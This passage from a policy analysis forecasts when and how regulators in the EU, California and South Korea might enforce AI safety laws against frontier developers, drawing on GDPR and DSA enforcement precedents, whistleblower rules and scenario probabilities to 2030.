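Much of what the laws require puts little burden on developers. According to the think tank Brookings, California's law, SB 53, mostly turns practices that large companies already claim to follow into duties. Anthropic says on its site that it supported SB 53 and has published the framework the law requires. This is good evidence that developers will not break rules for the sake of it, but weaker evidence about what they would do if compliance delayed their best model by three months.

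Customers and investors can add to the pressure on developers to comply. Brookings expects safety reports to become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions. A bank that builds its services on a model answers to its own regulators and can refuse to sign a contract without a safety report. But the bank, like the authorities, will find it easier to check that a report exists than to judge its quality.

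Lawsuits are a more immediate threat. The Future of Life Institute notes that families have brought a growing number of wrongful death claims against OpenAI, Google and other companies over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide. A court can order damages for harm that has happened even if the regulator is slow, and a developer that skipped a required test will find its case harder to defend. Lawsuits deter carelessness with ordinary users better than they deter risking a rare disaster, because the damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns.

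A company also can't break a rule on purpose without some of its people knowing. Suppose that 20 engineers know their company skipped an evaluation, and that each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is 33 percent, and with 50 engineers it would be 64 percent. Both are higher than the 30 percent chance of a sanction assumed earlier, though a report is only the start of a case.

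The law firm Steptoe notes that SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue employers that retaliate. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies, and one of them removed contractors. If ten of the 20 engineers were contractors who kept quiet for this reason, the chance of a report would fall to 18 percent. Managers could also limit how many people know. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee, which may discourage others from speaking up.

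There is also a case for starting gently, because a regulator that does not yet know what a good risk assessment looks like could easily fine the wrong company. The EU's year without sanctions gave developers time to work with the AI Office on meeting its standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Ziosi writes that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait leave the public exposed.

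Developers gain from early cooperation too, since they can influence standards that they will have to meet for years. But the regulator risks becoming dependent on their goodwill. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that outside evaluators may soften their conclusions because they need the developer's permission to test its next model. The AI Office is in a better position because it can demand access, but only if it is willing to use that power against a company that has been helpful.

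Deliberate breaches are therefore most likely when compliance would delay an important release, outsiders cannot see the breach and few employees know about it. A skipped or shortened test of an internal model meets all three conditions, so an authority that wants to prevent deliberate breaches should check for skipped or shortened internal tests first.

### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea chose to start enforcing its AI law slowly. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and some companies and politicians wanted to suspend the regulatory parts before they took effect. *South Korea rejects call for suspension of AI regulatory provisions* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the government refused and offered a grace period on fines instead. The duties took effect in January 2026 as planned, with the science ministry holding back from most investigations and fines.

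Under the Act, the ministry can fine a company for violations such as failing to appoint a representative in Korea, refusing an inspection or disobeying an order to correct a fault, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

The International Trade Administration says foreign companies may need a representative if they have at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in yearly revenue, at least 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of a million daily users in South Korea. Every frontier developer with many Korean customers probably meets at least one of these tests.

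A grace period that the government announces in advance should damage credibility less than unexplained inaction. In the earlier example, lawyers lowered their estimate because a strict authority would probably have acted. If the authority has announced that it will not act, even a strict one will hold off, so the lawyers learn nothing from a year without enforcement and their estimate stays at 35 percent.

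The announcement may still give lawyers reason to expect a lenient regulator after the grace period as well. An analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents that describe the grace period's aim as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government also renamed the body that oversees the law from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, which, according to the analysis, marks a shift from oversight to economic growth.

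Public activity under the Act has so far consisted of supporting businesses and reviewing the rules. *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reports that the ministry set up a support desk for businesses. The ministry also planned a task force, starting in February 2026, to review the Act and its guidelines, according to the legal publisher Chambers. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* concludes that many implementation problems remain. There appear to be no public reports of investigations or fines under the Act, and no public survey of whether companies used the year to prepare.

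Korea's grace period probably has little direct effect on frontier developers, because the Act's small fines would hardly deter them even if enforced. The lack of an end date is a bigger weakness. The EU set an end date for its own year without sanctions, but Korea has set only a minimum of one year, so even after 22 January 2027 a company that has done nothing to comply will not know whether it is late.

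## What the cases have in common, and a forecast to 2030

The table compares the main cases. Months are counted from the start of the authority's powers, except for ChatGPT (from the March 2023 data leak) and Clearview (from the first complaints). South Korea is not included because its ministry has not yet used its powers to fine.

| Case | Clock starts | First large sanction | Lag in months | Who decides | Staff | Does an appeal suspend payment? | What changed conduct |
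|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies, France | May 2018 | €100 million, Google, December 2020 | 30 | National authority | 225 (2020) | No | Inspections and repeated fines |
| GDPR, Ireland | May 2018 | €225 million, WhatsApp, August 2021 | 39 | Lead authority, but others can object | Budget of €19.1 million (2021) | Yes | Open inquiries, in part |
| ChatGPT, Italy | March 2023 | Ban, March 2023; €15 million, November 2024 | Under 1; 19 | National authority | 178 (2024) | Yes, with a guarantee | The ban |
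| Clearview | May 2021 | €20 million, Italy, March 2022 | 10 | Five national authorities | Varies | Clearview ignored the EU fines | Nothing visible |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | August 2023 | €120 million, X, December 2025 | 27 | European Commission | About 200 (2025 target) | No, but a guarantee can replace payment | Threat to suspend a feature; fines |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2026 | None | 4 so far | European Commission | 145 (July 2026) | No | Too early to tell |
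| SB 53, California | January 2026 | None | 11 so far | Attorney General sues, court decides | No dedicated office | No penalty before a judgment | Nothing visible |

### Which factors go with credibility

Companies moved fastest when an authority threatened something they were selling. OpenAI met most of Italy's demands within a month of the ban, and TikTok suspended its rewards scheme two days after the Commission threatened to do so. Such a threat works only on a company that wants to do business in the authority's market, so it would not work on Clearview or, apparently, on DeepSeek.

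Breaches that are easy to prove also tend to lead to quicker sanctions, as with the French cookie fines. Temu is a partial exception. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* says the Commission based its €200 million fine heavily on flaws in Temu's 2024 risk assessment. Yet that case took five months less than the one against X, which concerned much simpler duties, so a case about a vague duty need not be slow. But anyone can order a toy from Temu and see whether it is dangerous, while the AI Office has no equally easy way to check a developer's risk assessment.

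Making companies pay or provide a guarantee during an appeal clearly helps regulators collect fines. Its effect on conduct is harder to see, since TikTok and Meta changed some practices in Ireland while they still owed hundreds of millions of euros.

Staff numbers and maximum fines correspond poorly to credibility. Germany has by far the most data protection staff in Europe and still reported a shortage. In 2020 France's regulator, with about a quarter as many people, fined Google less than nine months after inspecting its use of cookies. Three authorities imposed the maximum fine on Clearview and collected nothing. An authority presumably needs some minimum number of skilled staff, but these cases don't show what that minimum is.

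These conclusions come from seven famous cases, not a random sample. Most involve large technology companies, several of which appear in more than one row of the table. Disputes that regulators settle informally rarely become public, so the table probably understates what persuasion achieves. The factors also occur together. Italy's action against ChatGPT was quick, threatened sales and targeted a company that wanted to return to the Italian market, so we can't tell from that case alone which factor mattered most.

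### From an information request to formal proceedings

The AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. Under the DSA, 18 companies had received at least one similar request, according to the European Commission's list of enforcement steps, updated in November 2026. Eleven of them later faced formal proceedings, eight within a year of the first request. But the Commission has sent YouTube five requests since 2023 without opening proceedings against Google.

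Based on the DSA record alone, the chance of proceedings within a year would therefore be a little under one in two. The figure should be much higher here because the break-ins are public, the companies have admitted them, and Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans expect a decision in December or January. An 85 percent chance of proceedings against at least one of the two companies by the end of June 2027 seems reasonable.

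### Dates from earlier cases

If the Commission opens proceedings in January 2027, its DSA cases are a guide to how long they might take. The first preliminary findings in those cases came 7 months after proceedings opened for X, 9 for Temu, 10 for three pornography sites, 15 for AliExpress and TikTok, and 18 for Meta. The Commission made commitments binding 3½ to 21½ months after opening proceedings, and issued fines after 19, 24 and 28 months. X paid its fine or provided a guarantee about three months after the decision.

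Court rulings take much longer. WhatsApp's appeal against its August 2021 fine was still pending in April 2026, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's online table, *Fines*. In a competition case, the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in June 2017, and the EU's Court of Justice gave its final ruling in September 2024. The forecast table is based on an assumption of five to seven years from a fine to a final ruling.

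| Step | Months after opening under the DSA | Date if proceedings open in January 2027 | Author's adjusted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary findings | 7 to 18 | August 2027 to July 2028 | October 2027 to December 2028 |
| First binding measure or commitment | 3½ to 21½ | April 2027 to October 2028 | June 2027 to March 2029 |
| First fine | 19 to 28 | August 2028 to May 2029 | September 2028 to December 2030 |
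| Payment or guarantee | 22 to 31 | November 2028 to August 2029 | December 2028 to March 2031 |
| Final court ruling | More than 79 | 2033 to 2036 | 2033 to 2037 |

If the step happens, the adjusted ranges should contain the real date about four times in five. An emergency restriction on a model would not follow this timetable, because the Commission can impose one before opening proceedings.

GDPR cases suggest later dates. Thirteen Irish fines on technology companies have starting dates that are known at least roughly, mostly from the inquiry numbers in the Data Protection Commission's table. These cases took between 19 and 81 months, with a median of 43. A case that started in January 2027 would end in August 2030 if it took the median time, and in October 2033 if it took as long as the slowest.

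The three DSA fines make the Commission look quicker than it is, because they leave out the companies it has not fined. By the end of October 2024 it had opened proceedings against X, TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and Temu. It fined two of the five within 24 months and a third after 28. It still has not fined Meta or TikTok, though TikTok settled two of its cases. A better base rate is therefore a 60 percent chance of a fine within 28 months of opening proceedings.

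Multiplying that by the 85 percent chance of proceedings gives 51 percent by about the middle of 2029.

### Adjusting for what is different about AI

The next table shows how the author gets from the Irish median to a central estimate for a first fine. The numbers after the first two rows are judgments, not measurements.

| Factor | Change in months | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Median Irish GDPR case | | 43 |
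| Central enforcement by the Commission | −19 | 24 |
| Few companies to supervise | −2 | 22 |
| Public incidents that the companies admit | −3 | 19 |
| Thin staffing | +4 | 23 |
| Dispute over the research exemption | +4 | 27 |
| Pressure from the US government | +2 | 29 |

Twenty-nine months from January 2027 is June 2029. The reduction for central enforcement is the gap between the Irish median and the DSA average, so it also includes the effect of anything else that makes Irish cases slow.

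The AI Office can watch every frontier developer, and it did not have to discover the break-ins itself. Both advantages help mainly at the start. After that, the Office needs people who can read the evidence and defend their conclusions in court, and its safety team had only 38 people in July. Their workload will probably grow because the Office now takes complaints from the public. Ireland's data protection authority received 45 percent more new cases in 2025 than in 2024, according to McCann FitzGerald.

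The formal deadlines add little to the delay. For example, a developer's outside lawyers and experts have one week after seeing the unredacted file to request non-confidential versions of further documents, under the regulation reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). But the Commission took 10 to 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a fine under the DSA. It presumably spent most of that time on its own analysis and drafting, which more staff could speed up.

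The research exemption could delay enforcement by more than four months. If the Commission decides it can't safely bring a case over tests of unreleased models, it may have to investigate released models instead and start collecting evidence again.

This forecast allows only two months for US pressure because the signals from Washington are mixed. Senator Ted Cruz called for sanctions against the EU after the fine on X, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. But the law firm Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) mentions an August report that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models. A government building such a regulator would find it awkward to attack the EU for having one. Pressure may well affect the size of a fine more than its date, as it probably did with X.

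The chance of a first AI Act fine on a frontier developer is roughly 50 percent by the end of 2029, given the expected delay of about five months compared with the DSA. It rises to about 60 percent by the end of 2030, because slower cases may finish and the Commission may pursue other developers.

Fines under two earlier EU laws offer a rough check on the timing. France fined Google under the GDPR eight months after that law took effect, and the first DSA fine took 27 months. Counted from August 2026, those intervals end in April 2027 and November 2028. April 2027 looks far too early, because the French regulator was dealing with a breach that was already complete and could impose the fine without other authorities' agreement. November 2028 falls within the adjusted range.

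### What others have predicted

No prediction platform seems to have a public forecast for the first AI Act fine. The closest is *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action*, a question on the play-money market Manifold. In May 2026, the market put the chance of formal action against a frontier developer by the end of the year at 63 percent. A formal request for information counts, so the Office appears to have met the condition already. The market was small, and the question does not cover penalties.

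In November 2025, 85 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 35 percent chance that the Commission would designate at least one model as posing systemic risk by the end of that year (Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025)). Designation is an administrative step, not a sanction, but the forecasters evidently did not expect the Commission to take it soon.

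Named experts have mostly avoided giving dates. In May 2026 Christoph described a "credibility window" in the first months of enforcement and compared it with the early DSA, when the Commission opened cases within months but fined nobody in the first year. He thought the early proceedings alone had made platforms take the law more seriously. He also warned that if the first dialogues with AI developers produced only vague assurances, the developers would conclude that the Office did not want a confrontation. Touzet likewise expected the first three to six months to shape what followed.

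Forecasts from inside the Commission have a mixed record. Kroet's July 2024 report that several preliminary findings could follow that year was months too early. *Big Tech companies to face steady stream of EU digital-law actions* (Newman and Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a senior official announced monthly enforcement actions under the DSA in June 2026. The Commission's list shows seven significant steps between then and early November, including the AliExpress fine, and new preliminary findings against Meta followed in December. Four of the seven came in July, and none came in August or September apart from new designations. This pace is faster than before, so the DSA's early lags are a slightly too pessimistic guide to the AI Act.

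### Three paths to 2030

The estimates below are the author's own. They concern the EU because only its fines are large enough to deter a frontier developer directly.

On the **early credible action** path, the Commission obtains a binding result on safety from at least one frontier developer by the end of 2028, and no court or legislature undoes it by 2030. A fine, a restriction or a binding commitment would count, but a sanction for a missing copyright document would not. The author puts the probability of this path at 35 percent.

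The DSA's record suggests why the figure is not higher. Four of the five early companies had accepted commitments or received a fine within 24 months, but only two or three of those results concerned the core duty to assess and reduce risk, depending on how AliExpress's commitments are counted. If that rate is taken as 50 percent, multiplying it by the 85 percent chance of proceedings gives about 43 percent. The research exemption and thin staffing lower the estimate to 35 percent.

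Early success will most likely come through a commitment from a company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they want stronger safety rules, and better containment of tests would be less of a burden for them than a long public case. The Commission would also keep some leverage, since it can reopen a closed case if a company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information. The danger is that the Commission accepts promises too vague to enforce, as national authorities critical of X feared in July.

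**A slow climb**, as under the GDPR, is the most likely path, at 40 percent. The powers stay intact and the Office keeps asking questions, but the first binding safety result arrives only in 2029 or 2030, or the case is still open at the end of 2030. Developers would gradually take the law more seriously, probably improving their paperwork before their testing, but they would replace the models under investigation several times in the meantime.

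**Erosion** has a probability of 25 percent. Of this, 8 percentage points are for legislators postponing or narrowing the powers, 7 for a court stopping the main case, and 10 for the Commission closing its cases without a binding result. Legislators have already delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules once. A court that ruled against the Commission by 2030 would most likely do so by suspending a measure, since a final ruling on a fine would come too late. Closing cases quietly gets the most weight because the Commission could do it without legislators or judges and present it as successful dialogue.

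The hypothetical developer with €30 billion in turnover shows how much the choice of path matters. The calculation assumes the maximum fine of €900 million, a 70 percent chance that the fine is upheld on appeal, and a discount rate of 10 percent.

| Path | Probability | Chance of a sanction for a breach | Years to payment | Expected penalty today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early credible action | 35% | 0.6 | 2 | €312 million |
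| Slow climb | 40% | 0.3 | 3.5 | €135 million |
| Erosion | 25% | 0.05 | 6 | €18 million |

Given these probabilities, the expected penalty is about €168 million. That is less than the €200 million the developer gained by skipping a safety evaluation in the earlier example, so only early action would deter it. If the Commission imposed a third of the maximum fine, the expected penalty would be €104 million even with early action. A fine that low is a realistic worry because X's fine was well below its legal maximum. A believable threat to restrict a model therefore matters more than the date of the first fine.

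### Signs that would change the estimates

| Date | Sign | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 December 2026 | The Commission rules on AliExpress's plan to fix its breaches | Small: rejection would suggest that it follows up its fines |
| 22 January 2027 | South Korea's minimum grace period ends | None for the EU; a new extension would weaken the Korean law further |
| By 30 June 2027 | Proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic | Early action rises to 40 percent if they open, and falls to about 10 if they don't |
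| End of 2027 | Size of the AI Office's safety team | Early action falls by 5 points if the team still has fewer than 50 people |
| By December 2028 | Preliminary findings on a frontier developer | If there are none, erosion rises to at least 40 percent |
| 2028 or later | First ruling on X's fine | Erosion rises by about 10 points if the court rejects the Commission's method |

According to *DSA tracker #10*, from the newsletter datalawgy, AliExpress had until 20 October to submit its plan, and the national authorities' board and the Commission then each had a month to respond. The Commission can impose periodic penalties if the company does not comply. The Commission accepted Temu's plan in October, five months after the fine.

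The X litigation could affect AI cases years before a court hears one. heise online reports that X, its parent company and Musk filed three separate actions on 16 February 2026, and that X expects the case to set precedents on how the Commission calculates penalties. A narrow ruling on blue checkmarks would change little, but a ruling that the Commission had denied X a fair procedure would matter much more, because the Commission will also investigate and fine AI developers.

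California will provide two new sources of information from January 2027, though both will be hard to interpret. The Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of reports from employees covered by SB 53's whistleblower rules, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk. The Office of Emergency Services' first summary of safety incidents is due on 1 January, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Both documents will combine and anonymise the reports, so readers won't learn which AI models were involved, as the California news site CalMatters (2025) points out. Readers also can't request the underlying reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law (text on the legal site CounselStack).

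A low number in the Attorney General's summary would be weak evidence that developers comply. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, notes that the law covers only some employees, does not clearly define which ones, and does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation. The incident report may also be incomplete. It may omit the Hugging Face break-in because the state's emergency office decided that the event fell below the reporting threshold.

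Developers would learn more from a high number of reports, especially once they see what the state does next. If employees send a dozen reports and no case under SB 53 follows by the end of 2027, the developers' lawyers will know that the state had inside information and did not use it. That would damage the law's credibility more than a summary showing no reports. The author estimates a 40 percent chance that California sues a frontier developer under SB 53 itself by the end of 2028, and would raise that to about 60 percent if the first summary shows several reports about catastrophic risk.
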